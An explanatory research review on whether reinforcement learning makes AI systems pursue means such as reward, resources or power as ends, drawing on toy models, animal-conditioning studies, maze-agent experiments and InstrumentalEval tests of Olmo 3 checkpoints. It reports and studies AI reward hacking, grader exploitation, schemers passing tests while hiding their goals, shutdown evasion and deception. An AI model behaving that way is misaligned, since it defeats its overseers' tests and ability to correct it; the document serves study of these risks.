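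A mistaken belief can look like a new final goal. Mallen describes an AI that loses reward because it refuses to write code that just returns the answer a faulty test expects. Training might make the AI want to pass faulty tests, or believe that its developers want such code. The two results are indistinguishable until someone convinces the AI that its developers don't want such code. Then only the AI with the mistaken belief should stop writing it. Similarly, a model that always secures extra computing time may simply overestimate how often it will need it, and good evidence could correct that.

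### A general motive against many local skills

*Physics of RL* gives a small mathematical model of how general motives compete with local habits. Three quantities change during training: the share *p* of attempts that include reward-seeking reasoning, the success rate *s*₁ of those attempts, and the success rate *s*₀ of the others. The difference *s*₁ − *s*₀ is the skill gap. Learnability is how fast a success rate improves with practice, and the AI gets practice at each kind of attempt only by making attempts of that kind.

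A minimal version for one environment follows from the overall success rate, *ps*₁ + (1 − *p*)*s*₀. If training moves each quantity in the direction that raises this rate, then

- the log-odds of *p* rise in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*)(*s*₁ − *s*₀)
- the log-odds of *s*₁ rise in proportion to *p* × *s*₁(1 − *s*₁)
- the log-odds of *s*₀ rise in proportion to (1 − *p*) × *s*₀(1 − *s*₀)

Suppose reward-seeking reasoning occurs in 1% of attempts and succeeds 60% of the time, while ordinary attempts succeed 40% of the time, and training changes all three quantities at the same basic speed. Ordinary attempts get 99% of the practice, and by the time their success rate reaches 60%, the share of reward-seeking attempts is still only about 1.003%. Reward-seeking was too rare to spread before its advantage disappeared. It can win in a single environment if ordinary skill improves slowly. It can also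 win without any initial advantage if its own skill improves fast enough, and one commenter suggests that thinking about reward could help an AI discover good strategies.

Training on more environments changes the result because learning can transfer between them. Suppose an increase in reward-seeking carries over fully to the other environments, while skill at each task doesn't carry over at all. In the example above, reward-seeking would then spread to half of all attempts before ordinary skill caught up if training covered roughly 300 environments. If reward-seeking began in 0.1% of attempts instead of 1%, this would require roughly 3,000 environments. *Physics of RL* finds a similar pattern over a wide range. The rarer reward-seeking is at first, the more varied training has to be for it to outpace ordinary skill, and the boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a straight line on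 a log-log plot.

The paper also simulates varied environments, each represented as a point in an abstract space of either four or a hundred dimensions. Transfer is stronger between nearby points, and starting rates and learning speeds vary at random. Reward-seeking still grows with the variety of environments, as long as it gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as ordinary skill.

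This condition is crucial, and it may well fail, because variety favours whatever transfers best and general competence may transfer as well as any motive. If ordinary skill carried over fully in the example with 300 environments, it would speed up as much as the motive did, and reward-seeking would stay near 1%. A commenter on *Physics of RL* observes that arithmetic probably generalises very well without being a form of reward-seeking. The same is true of reading a problem carefully or testing a program before submitting it.

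The same commenter objects that the model ignores how hard skills are to learn and how much reasoning a motive requires, either of which could change the outcome. If every local skill is hard to learn, a general motive that can replace many of them has an advantage. But if reward-seeking requires local skills anyway, because knowing what the grader rewards doesn't tell the AI how to repair the program, then reasoning about reward is extra work. *Physics of RL* acknowledges that it ignores penalties for lengthy reasoning. It also assumes that getting better at a task by ordinary means doesn't help reward-seeking attempts at the same task, and concedes that this is probably unrealistic. Relaxing that assumption would make it easier for training to select reward-seeking.

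*Physics of RL* notes that its argument could also apply to instrumental power-seeking. The skill gap *s*₁ − *s*₀ would then be the average gain from attempts in which the AI first secures resources or access. The proposed tests would also apply. Researchers would teach a language model to reason in a certain way in some attempts, give that reasoning a known advantage, and run RL on one environment and on many to see whether its growth follows the predicted curve.

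### Measuring what makes a trait spread

In December 2026, Apollo Research and co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced a more formal approach, Trait Selection Decomposition. It describes quantitatively the training pressures that raise or lower how often a trait appears in a model's attempts. One purpose is to help developers identify which pressure makes a misaligned trait more common, so they can address the cause when they might otherwise only suppress the symptom. The researchers verified the framework empirically on several models and RL pipelines, which gives it a firmer basis than models that exist only as simulations.

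A trait can spread without being useful, so the pressures need to be separated. Suppose a model mentions its grader in 30% of successful attempts and 10% of failed ones. Mentioning the grader may have helped it succeed. Or the model may mention graders mainly in long, careful attempts, which succeed because of the care. The trait may also have been useful only in another task and carried over. Training makes the mentions more common in all three cases, but rewriting the grader's instructions would help only if the mentions earn reward by exploiting those instructions.

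The framework predicts that more varied training, at a fixed amount of computing power, favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. This is plausible because variety reduces practice of the environment-specific skills that compete with a general strategy, without reducing practice of the general strategy itself. If a developer divides 30,000 episodes among 30 environments, the skill specific to each environment gets 1,000 episodes of practice, but with 3,000 environments it gets only ten. A strategy that transfers fully between environments gets practice in all 30,000 episodes either way.

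This gives some support to step 3 of the argument about learning agents, since securing resources can also work in many environments. But the prediction compares general strategies with local ones. It doesn't determine which general strategy will prevail, and several of them benefit equally from variety.

### The starting mix

When two motives earn the same reward, the outcome can depend on which was more common at the start. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* considers a policy with one adjustable number for each of three options, two of which are equally good. Each update to an option's number is proportional to the option's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. The more probable of the two good options therefore gets the larger increase, which makes it even more probable.

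Training can turn a modest initial difference between motives into a large one. Suppose a model fails in 90% of its attempts, succeeds out of a wish to help in 6%, and succeeds out of a wish for a high score in 4%. Both wishes always lead to success. Helpfulness accounts for 60% of the successes at first. If training follows the average update, that share rises to about 82% by the time the model succeeds in 90% of attempts, and about 92% by the time it succeeds in 99%. If the starting shares were reversed, the wish for a high score would account for these percentages instead. The training curves would be identical, so a developer could learn which motive had become dominant only by testing the model in situations where the two lead to different actions.

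Chance also matters, because real training samples a limited number of attempts. In simulations that start with the two good options equal, different runs settle on different ones. Small batches and large updates make the outcomes vary more. Mallen describes a related possibility in which a model tries an exploit a few times early in training, gets caught, and never tries it again, although a subtler version would have earned reward.

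In this model, the strategy with the higher reward eventually takes over from any starting mix. In another of its examples, honest work succeeds on 80% of tasks and cheating succeeds on all of them. If cheating is rare enough at first, the policy learns honest work and stays with it for a long time, but further training turns it towards cheating. A developer who stopped training before that change would have an honest policy. A long period of stability is therefore poor evidence that a higher-reward alternative won't later displace a learned instrumental goal.

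How much a motive gains from an early lead over an equally rewarded one depends on the algorithm. If the update omits the factor for each option's own probability, as in the method Hennes and colleagues proposed, the two motives keep their original proportions, and a 60% share stays at 60%. In language models, however, an update on one attempt also changes the probability of others. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation for this in which an attempt's probability grows in proportion to its current size and to a sum over other attempts, each weighted by how common it is, how well it scored, and how strongly it is linked to the first. If attempts that share a motive are strongly linked, a common motive gets extra support even under an algorithm that would otherwise preserve proportions.

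*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* concludes that developers should care which motives a model tries out, because RL can reinforce only those. Developers can influence which motives it tries by fine-tuning it on examples before RL begins. They can also try to change which motive is reinforced when a behaviour is rewarded. In inoculation prompting, for example, they tell the model during training that exploiting the grader is allowed, so that an exploit counts as following instructions. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, warns that this might instead strengthen reward-seeking and tie it to features of the environments where developers use the method.

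Another of Puria's examples is removing a model's general knowledge of how automated graders work, which seems a sensible way to prevent reward-seeking but might make the model take people's requests too literally. The model may currently follow automated graders to the letter because it recognises them, while trying harder to understand what people mean. It might stop making that distinction if it could no longer tell graders from people. Puria does not consider this the most likely outcome, but uses it to show how little anyone can yet predict about such interventions.

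### Power, reward or competence

Varied training could favour several general motives, which differ in how well they handle tasks where extra resources are useless. Suppose securing extra resources is like the earlier step, which helped in six tasks out of ten and did harm in the other four. Always securing them would lower the average score slightly, while securing them only where they help would raise it by 0.18 points. A reward-seeker and a model that wants to do the task well can both learn to be selective, but a model that wants resources for their own sake has no reason to be. As long as training includes enough tasks of both kinds, it should favour models that gather resources only when doing so serves another motive.

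Mallen distinguishes two places where power can appear in the causal graph. Gathering resources inside a coding environment comes before reward and helps to cause it. A motive to gather resources is not maximally fit by itself, because the AI needs other motives to complete the task and collect the reward. Long-term power comes after deployment, and a schemer would want it to achieve a distant goal. Training can reward the first kind of power-seeking directly, but it can favour the second only if the AI already has a distant goal and understands that behaving well now will help it later. Even then, the same disuse that turns means into ends could leave the AI wanting reward instead.

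Power could still become a final goal if securing resources helped in almost every task and had no downside. A model that valued resources for their own sake, and also did its tasks, would then get as much reward as one that valued them as a means, so the outcome would depend heavily on how common each motive was when RL began. At that point, a language model trained on human writing probably reasons far more often about the task in front of it than about resources as an end, which would make power less likely to become a final goal.

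Whether training favors reward-seeking over plain competence depends heavily on the grader. If the grader always rewards good work and nothing else, a model that tries to do good work can score as high as one that tries to please the grader, without having to think about grading. Reward-seeking gains an advantage where the grader makes mistakes that a model can exploit or where the instructions don't make clear what counts as success. If reward-seeking raises the average score by 0.05, it takes about 22,000 updates to grow from 1% to 50% of attempts at the same learning rate as before. With an advantage of 0.2, it takes about 5,400. Better graders should therefore slow the spread of reward-seeking, though Mallen expects accurate grading to become harder as companies train models on more difficult tasks.

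The evidence on whether RL increases reward-seeking is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found that reward-seeking grew during RL in versions of OpenAI's o3. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) did not find this effect in the open model Olmo 3.

A reward-seeker would still have instrumental goals, but mostly modest ones. If it cares only about the reward for its present task, it has reason to secure whatever helps with that task but little reason to accumulate power for years. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis, partly because the goal is simple and needs no extra instrumental reasoning, and applies the same argument to other fitness-seekers. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes fitness-seekers as more likely than classic schemers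 and easier to defend against, since separate copies generally don't share a goal and modest payments would satisfy many of them. It still predicts that vastly superhuman fitness-seekers would pose an enormous risk of loss of control.

Developers also select models by testing them before release, and this selection can work against the motives that reward favours. A test that really offers a reward exposes a reward-seeker, because the reward-seeker takes it. A schemer, or an AI that wants to keep its influence, has a reason to pass every test it recognises. Mallen therefore worries that repeated testing and retraining could remove the reward-seekers and, if developers can't reliably identify the AIs best at hiding what they want, leave those in place. Such AIs would have the strongest reasons to seek lasting power, even though reward during training had done little to make power itself attractive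 to them.

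## Experiments in which a learned means outlived its purpose

To test whether a learned means persists once it has stopped being useful, experimenters train an animal, a person or a program on a task in which some step leads to reward. They then change the situation so that the step no longer helps, and watch whether the learner keeps taking it. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1930s, and AI researchers began running them around 2020, mostly with small agents that play video games.

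Gordon Allport proposed in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937) that a motive that began as a means to something else can become independent of it. In one of his examples, a man goes to sea to earn a living and still longs for the sea years later, as a rich banker. In another, a miser keeps adding to money he will never spend. These cases are suggestive, but nobody controlled what else the two men got from their pursuits. The sailor may always have enjoyed the company on board, for example, and so may miss something he wanted from the start. An experimenter can avoid this problem by choosing a means with no attraction of its own, such as pressing a lever.

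### Tokens that buy food

An object or signal that regularly comes before food can become rewarding itself, and psychologists call it a conditioned reinforcer. J. B. Wolfe gave a classic demonstration in *Effectiveness of Token Rewards for Chimpanzees* (1936). Chimpanzees learned to put tokens into a vending machine that released grapes, and would then lift a weighted lever to earn more tokens. They preferred these tokens to brass ones that couldn't be exchanged for anything. When one kind of token could be exchanged for food and another for water, the animals tended to pick the kind that would get them whatever they currently lacked. The chimpanzees apparently still treated tokens as a means, since an animal that valued them for their own sake would have had no reason to switch.

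*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) points out that in programs that use temporal-difference learning, states that predict reward come to act as rewards themselves. The effect should fade when the prediction fails, because each time such a state occurs without reward, its stored value falls. B. F. Skinner described a similar decline in *The Behavior of Organisms* (1938). Rats that had heard a food dispenser click whenever food arrived learned to press a lever that produced only the click, but they pressed less and less as the clicks kept coming without food.

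The decline is slower if the signal never reliably predicted the reward. In *Durable Secondary Reinforcement* (1957), Donald Zimmerman first sounded a buzzer before every drink of water and later gave water after only some of the buzzes. The rats then worked for the buzzer alone for an unusually long time. If water follows one buzz in ten, twenty buzzes in a row will bring no water about 12% of the time, so a rat needs a long run of unrewarded buzzes to notice that the water has stopped. A simple TD learner would not show this effect, because each failure lowers its estimate by the same proportion however unreliable the reward used to be. An agent that infers what situation it is in could show it.

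Some trained animals kept handling a token even when this delayed their food. Keller and Marian Breland, who trained animals for commercial shows, described several cases in *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961). A raccoon that had to drop two coins into a box to get food kept rubbing them together instead, sometimes for minutes. Pigs that carried wooden coins to a large piggy bank did well at first, but over the following weeks they began to drop the coins and root at them with their snouts, so their food came later and later. The behaviour grew worse with continued training, even though the animals lost food because of it. The Brelands attributed it to instinct, since raccoons and pigs handle food in these ways. The cases are therefore weak evidence about programs, which have no such instincts.

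### Short and long training

Another way to remove the purpose of a learned means is to make the reward unattractive, which psychologists call outcome devaluation. Christopher Adams used this method in *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation* (1982). Rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. One group earned pellets for 100 presses and another for 500. Adams then gave some rats in each group an injection that made them ill after eating the pellets, so they developed an aversion to the pellets. He then returned all the rats to the lever.

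The lever delivered no pellets during this test, so the rats could not learn afresh that pressing led to something unpleasant. A rat could press less only by combining two things it already knew, that the lever brought pellets and that pellets were now bad. Among the rats with 100 rewarded presses, those with the aversion pressed less than those without it. After 500 rewarded presses, the aversion made no clear difference.

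Adams's result supports the claim that long training can make a means outlast its purpose, but it is evidence of habit, not functional autonomy. The test did not show whether a rat would look for another route to the lever if something blocked the usual one.

The kind of training matters as well as the amount. In *Choice and Contingency in the Development of Habitual Responding* (2010), Kosaki and Dickinson trained some rats to perform two actions that earned two different foods. These rats still responded to devaluation after long training, while rats trained on only one action did not. A rat with two foods to choose between has a reason to keep track of which action brings which food. Varied training may protect an AI agent in the same way, if the variety makes it keep track of what its actions are for.

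Researchers have found the effect of long training much harder to produce in people. Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty reported it in *A Specific Role for Posterior Dorsolateral Striatum in Human Habit Learning* (2009). Their participants pressed buttons for two snacks and then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those with little training pressed less for that snack afterwards, while those with more training kept pressing. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), de Wit, Kindt and colleagues tried five times to produce the effect. In two experiments people learned to avoid something unpleasant, one used a task designed to provoke slips of action, and two repeated the snack experiment. Longer training did not make people less sensitive to devaluation in any of the five experiments.

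People may nevertheless have formed habits that these tests failed to detect. Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues investigated this in *Time-Dependent Competition Between Goal-Directed and Habitual Response Preparation* (2019). Participants practised pressing a particular key for each of several symbols, then the researchers changed some of the pairings. Participants pressed the new key when they had enough time, but often pressed the old one when they had to respond within a fraction of a second. The habit had persisted, but a moment's thought was enough to override it, so whether an outdated means shows up in behaviour can depend on how much the learner thinks before acting.

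### Keys and chests

In 2019, Matthew Barnett proposed a game to test whether an artificial agent would come to treat a means as an end. The agent moves through a maze with keys and locked chests. It picks up any key it touches, and opening a chest uses up one key. The agent earns reward only for opening chests, so keys are useful only as a means of opening them.

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) adapted an existing maze game and trained an agent for 200 million time steps on up to 100,000 mazes with twice as many chests as keys. They then reversed the ratio, so that half the keys were useless. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it noticed the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode trying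 to reach them.

Koch and colleagues describe the learned objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest the agent learned this partly because it came across keys more often than it opened chests, so keys gave it a more frequent sign of progress. They list other features that should make a substitute goal easier to learn, such as being simpler than the true goal or easier to predict. Like Ngo and colleagues, they draw a parallel with human evolution, which left people with a taste for rich food that now often makes them overweight.

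The agent clearly kept pursuing a means after it stopped being useful, but the result is modest. Training had never included surplus keys, so picking up every key was always sensible and the agent never had to learn when to stop. Collecting the surplus keys also did little harm. With the agent's discount rate of 0.999 per step, a detour for seven needless keys at six steps each lowers the value of the remaining chests by only about 4%. Chasing the keys on the display was a far worse mistake, but it looks more like an attraction to the sight of keys than a plan to own them. The agent had no memory and chose each action from the current picture alone.

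Koch and colleagues also examined their CoinRun agent, which ran to the end of the level and ignored a coin placed elsewhere. The agent had a policy, which chose its actions, and a critic, which estimated how valuable each situation was. The critic gave high values to situations near the wall at the end of the level, and the coin's presence made no detectable difference. The researchers then made the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time, even though the critic gave the highest value to the spot just before it. The critic had learned to value the wall, but the policy had learned to move right. A high learned value for a means therefore doesn't show that the agent will pursue it.

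More varied training reduced the CoinRun mistake. Koch and colleagues trained further agents with the coin in a random place in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels, and the agents ignored the coin less often as that share rose. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with the coin placed at random within the last fifth of each level could find coins anywhere, including in parts of the level where it had never seen one.

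### How often the means must fail

To train an agent to collect only the keys it needs, a designer has to include levels with surplus keys. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues measured how common such levels have to be. They built a new version of the game in which a mouse has at most 128 steps in a small maze. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and key-rich levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. The mouse can open at most three chests in either kind of level, so collecting extra keys only uses up time.

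With standard training, the mouse kept collecting too many keys in key-rich levels until those levels made up about 10% of its training. In another game, the mouse had to reach a piece of cheese that usually lay on a dish, and putting the cheese elsewhere in about 1% of training levels was enough to stop it from going to the dish. The difference may be partly because going to the dish ended the episode without reward, while a detour for keys only delayed reward. That can't fully explain it, because a mouse that learned to run to the corner where the cheese usually lay kept doing so until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of training levels, even though that mistake could also leave it with no reward.

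Training can leave a wrong goal in place if that goal rarely lowers the score. Suppose collecting needless keys lowers the score by 0.3 in key-rich levels, and these levels make up 1% of training. The average loss is then 0.003. If training stops when the policy is within 0.01 of the best possible average, a policy that hoards keys is good enough. If training continues, such a small average loss takes a long time to correct. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, when scores run from 0 to 1, a policy that pursues the wrong goal can come within any given tolerance of the best average score, as long as the share of levels where the mistake lowers the score is no larger than that tolerance.

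Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy is to train the agent on the levels where its score falls furthest below the best achievable score. This shortfall is called regret. A second program, called an adversary, looks for levels with high regret and gives the agent more of them. If the mouse hoards keys, levels with many keys have high regret, so the adversary keeps supplying them until the mouse stops hoarding. The researchers prove that if a policy's worst regret is within a certain tolerance of the minimum, its score on any mix of the available levels is within the same tolerance of the best score.

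The method works well when the adversary is given the best achievable score. In the keys game, the researchers could calculate that score by comparing 21,600 orders of collecting keys and opening chests. Given this score, their most flexible adversary prevented the mistake at every nonzero share of key-rich levels they tried, down to one in 100,000. But when the adversary had to estimate the best score from the agent's past results, it did worse in this game than standard training. The agent had seldom done well in key-rich levels, so the estimate was too low and the calculated regret there was small. People who train agents for real work usually don't know the best possible result. The method also needs a scoring rule that is correct in unusual cases, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume.

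An agent can keep changing internally after its behaviour has settled. In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) followed a mouse learning to find cheese that was sometimes in the corner and sometimes elsewhere. They measured how strongly each part of the network responded when they made particular starting positions more common. The mouse learned in stages, and in the last stage its network kept getting simpler while its policy stayed almost the same. Training might therefore remove an unused check on whether a means still serves its purpose without any visible change in behaviour. Elliott and colleagues did not look for such a check, so their result shows only that there is time for one to disappear.

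### When the best reward function rewards a means

In the keys game, reward depended only on opening chests. Singh and colleagues asked when a reward function should also reward a means to the goal. They distinguished between an agent's reward, which is the signal it learns from, and its fitness, which is the standard by which evolution or a designer judges its whole life. They searched for the reward function that produced the highest average fitness across many environments.

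In one experiment, an agent lives for 75,000 time steps in a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The locations vary from one life to the next. Fitness is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. Drinking does not directly add to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions. The best gave a hungry agent −0.05 points per step if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it was not. Every function that outperformed the best one based on food alone penalised thirst.

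The size of the thirst penalty mattered much. Thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step, so a drink lasts ten steps on average. With a penalty of 0.04 points per step, a drink is worth about 0.4 points, a little less than the 0.51 points that an agent without thirst gains from one step of not being hungry. When the reward function valued relief from thirst much more highly, agents drank often but did not eat enough.

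A second experiment put food in boxes. The agent could get it only by opening a closed box and eating immediately. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's life and held food for the next 10,000. The best of about 54,000 reward functions rewarded the agent for opening boxes, even when it was hungry and found nothing inside. Agents with this reward function spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes and could exploit the food as soon as it appeared. Agents rewarded only for eating still had to learn that boxes were useful.

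Rewarding the means helps here because the learner has limited time. With enough time, the learning rule that Singh and colleagues used would find the best policy from a reward for food alone. With the extra reward, the agent doesn't have to discover a connection that holds in every environment it might live in, though it must still learn where food and water are. Evolution or a designer therefore has most reason to build in a means as an end when that means is useful in every environment.

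The agent cannot unlearn an end built into its reward function when circumstances change. If thirsty agents became able to eat, an agent with the best reward function from the first experiment would still have a reason to visit the water, because its reward would still depend on thirst. Singh and colleagues did not run this test, but the result follows from how the reward function works. By contrast, further training could remove a habit once the habit lowered the agent's reward.

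### How a small reward for a means can go wrong

Developers also reward intermediate steps to speed up learning, and Marklund and colleagues show how much harm this can do. In their three-state example, suppose the goal is worth 100 points, the intermediate state on the way to it costs 1 point, and the agent waits in the neutral state for 100 steps on average before it can move on. A full round then takes 102 steps and earns 99 points. If the designer instead credits the intermediate state with 5 points, a twentieth of the goal's reward, the agent's options look like this:

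| What the agent does | True points per step | Credited points per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps going round | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stays in the neutral state | 0 | 0 |
| Stays in the intermediate state | −1 | 5 |

An agent that maximises the credited score therefore stays in the intermediate state, but only because the average wait is long. If the wait averaged ten steps, a full round would earn 8.75 credited points per step, compared with 5 for staying put, and the agent would keep going round. With a credit of a twentieth of the goal's reward, staying earns more only if the average wait is longer than 19 steps.

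Marklund and colleagues call the underlying mistake conflation, which means mixing a state's value into its reward. In the example, being in the intermediate state is worth about 97 points more than being in the neutral state, because the goal is only one step away. A scoring rule with 98% true reward and 2% value is barely safe, but with a little over 2% value, the best policy is to stay in the intermediate state forever. They prove that even a smaller share of value leads to the same result in this environment if the wait is long enough and the goal's reward is large enough.

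Reward functions learned from human choices can easily contain this mistake. Someone who watches two clips of a warehouse robot may prefer the one that ends at the charger because deliveries will follow. Common methods of reward learning assume that people judge only the reward within each clip, so the preference counts as evidence that being at the charger is good in itself. Marklund and colleagues show that if people compare single steps and take the future into account correctly, the standard method learns the value function instead of the reward. They also cite an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues (2018), in which an agent played *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward function. It climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there indefinitely.

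An environment is vulnerable when it has states with high reward that the agent can't visit often, and states with high value but below-average reward that the agent can visit as often as it likes. Medical treatment could have both, as Marklund and colleagues illustrate with an AI therapist for people with compulsions. Curing a patient ends the treatment, while getting the patient to resist a compulsion for one minute is a useful exercise that the therapist can repeat every day. If the reward function credits the exercise, the therapist might never move on to longer ones. The same mistake could make an agent resist shutdown. If people want the agent to shut down and the reward function credits steps towards shutting down, the agent can earn more by repeating those steps than by finishing.

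A designer can avoid the problem by rewarding progress instead of position. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) that adding γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ leaves the best policies unchanged. Φ can be any function that assigns a fixed score to each state. The agent gains points when it moves to a better state and loses points when it moves back, so it can't collect the same gain repeatedly. It also gains nothing by staying where it is.

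TD learning uses stored value in this way. If a robot is at a charger with a stored value of 1 and stays there, it receives no reward and its TD error is 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1. The update discourages waiting at the charger, although the same rule encouraged going there. An agent that learns from a correct reward function is much less likely to get stuck at a means than one that maximises a reward function with value mixed into it. The three-state example shows what can happen once a means counts as an end, but it is not evidence that ordinary training will turn means into ends.

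### From small agents to large models

Thorstad accepts that a simple agent trained on one game may come to want keys for their own sake, but doubts that a system trained on text from nearly every field of human knowledge would do so. He expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems grow more capable and train in more environments, much as they do in people. He argues that any current language model can explain why it would be wrong to collect keys and ignore the chests. When he suggested hoarding keys to GPT-4o, it called the idea "counterproductive".

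The experiments support his view that broad training helps, but only when the training is broad in a particular way. The agent that hoarded keys had trained on up to 100,000 mazes with different layouts, but keys were scarce in all of them. In later experiments, it helped to include training in which the usual means sometimes failed, and a thousand new layouts would not have had the same effect. A language model has an advantage over these agents because it has been trained on text about shortages and surpluses before RL begins, and does not have to learn what a key is for from pictures and rewards.

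GPT-4o's answer about keys has the same weakness as its answer about curing cancer, because both were replies to direct questions. A direct question prompts the model to consider whether keys are useful, much as a slow test gives people time to remember that a symbol now goes with a different key. A mistake that barely lowers reward can survive training even if the model would recognise it when asked. If training doesn't penalise a coding model for using computing time, taking more than it needs lowers its reward even less than collecting surplus keys lowered the maze agent's.

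## Language models tracked through training

In 2026, several groups tested successive checkpoints of language models to see whether instrumental behaviour grows during RL, and their results disagree.

### A test built from Bostrom's list

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), by Yufei He and colleagues, introduced InstrumentalEval, the test closest to Bostrom's thesis. Its 76 written scenarios test a model for six kinds of behaviour: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, running copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. In one scenario, the model is helping to organise a climate conference and learns that influential sceptics plan to attend. It has to explain what it would do, including any steps that people might not notice at once. In another, the model is managing a five-day project when a team member falls ill on the first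 day, and it has to write a progress report for a boss who may replace it.

He et al. used the test to examine whether RL-based models pursue instrumental goals more often than other language models. Comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of RL, because the models also differ in size, data and other development choices.

The scenarios measure only what a model writes, and its answers have no real effect. A model may describe a plan it would never carry out, or do something in a real task that it would say it wouldn't do if asked. For this reason, other researchers stage shutdowns and let the model act. Some of the prompts also come close to requesting the behaviour. The conference scenario asks whether the model would consider "indirect or subtle approaches", so a model that offers some may just be answering the question. None of the six categories is plain resource gathering,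 the convergent goal that training has the most opportunity to reward.

### Sixteen checkpoints of Olmo 3

Alparslan and colleagues gave the 76 scenarios to 16 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B Think, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. The checkpoints cover supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, and then RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether an answer is correct. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1 for instrumental behaviour. The instrumental rate is the share of responses that scored at least 0.5.

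| Model and stage | Instrumental rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, after SFT | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| 7B, after preference training | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| 7B, RL step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| 7B, RL step 450 | 35.5% | 25.0–46.1% |
| 7B, RL step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| 7B, end of RL | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |
| 32B, after SFT | 35.5% | 25.0–46.1% |
| 32B, end of RL | 22.4% | 13.2–32.9% |

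Alparslan and colleagues describe a rise in early RL followed by a decline, but the decline is clearer than the rise. Most of the increase came during preference training, before RL began. The nine RL checkpoints from step 50 to step 450 average 38.0%, almost exactly the rate at the start of RL. The peak at step 200 is six scenarios above that starting point, and the neighbouring checkpoints show no similar increase, so it may be chance.

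Between SFT and the end of RL, 13 scenarios stopped producing instrumental responses and 3 started to. If each change were equally likely to go either way, 13 or more of the 16 would be decreases only about 1% of the time. The two formal tests that compare scores scenario by scenario lead to a similar conclusion, although the paper gives their p-values as 0.015 and 0.03 in the abstract but 0.009 and 0.02 in the main text. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if training had no effect.) All four values are below the customary threshold of 0.05, but the tests checked only for a decrease. Allowing for a change in either direction would roughly double the values, raising the abstract's second figure to 0.06.

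The size of the decline also depends on the cut-off. The instrumental rate fell by more than half between SFT and the end of RL, but the average score fell by only about a quarter, from 0.303 to 0.224. Many responses evidently moved from just above the 0.5 cut-off to just below it.

A larger problem is that the whole trajectory rests on the verdicts of one judge, GPT-4o. Alparslan and colleagues also had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash score the same responses, and the two judges agreed on 69% of verdicts on average, which they call moderate. But after SFT, GPT-4o labelled 25.0% of responses as instrumental and the judges agreed on 75.0%. At the end of RL, it labelled 11.8% as instrumental and they agreed on 88.2%. These are the agreement rates we would see if Gemini had labelled no responses as instrumental. The average difference between the judges' scores was 0.303 after SFT and 0.224 at the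 end, identical to GPT-4o's average scores, as it would be if Gemini had scored nearly everything zero. The other checkpoints fit the same pattern. Gemini's scores therefore give no independent support for a rise or a fall. Alparslan and colleagues recommend human ratings of a sample from each stage, which would help settle whether there was any instrumental behaviour to track.

### Why the rate might have fallen

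Alparslan and colleagues attribute the decline, if it is real, mainly to narrow rewards. A program that checks a mathematical answer or runs a piece of code gives a model little direct reason to acquire resources, protect itself or deceive anyone. That is a good reason to expect no growth in these behaviours, but it doesn't explain a decline, because the basic update rule leaves a behaviour without benefit or cost roughly unchanged.

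Alparslan and colleagues suggest that the rate fell because RL concentrates a model on responses that were already likely. Instrumental responses would then become rarer even though whatever produced them was still in the network, and an unusual prompt or further training might bring them back.

The rewards may also have been broader than this account assumes. Study notes on the model, *OLMo 3 Think*, describe an RL mix that included tasks without checkable answers, which a language model graded. Such a grader could give a low score to a reply that proposes to mislead the boss or sideline the sceptics. The decline would then result from training against the behaviour.

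The test's limit on response length could have contributed too. Each response was limited to 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, and Olmo 3 Think reasons step by step before it answers. RL often makes such reasoning longer. If more responses from later checkpoints were cut off before reaching a plan, the judge would have had less to detect, and the rate would have fallen even if the model's tendencies had not changed. The limit could also have raised the rate, since unfinished reasoning may mention a bad option that the model would later have rejected. Counting the truncated responses at each checkpoint, or repeating the test with a limit of 16,000 tokens, would show whether the limit matters.

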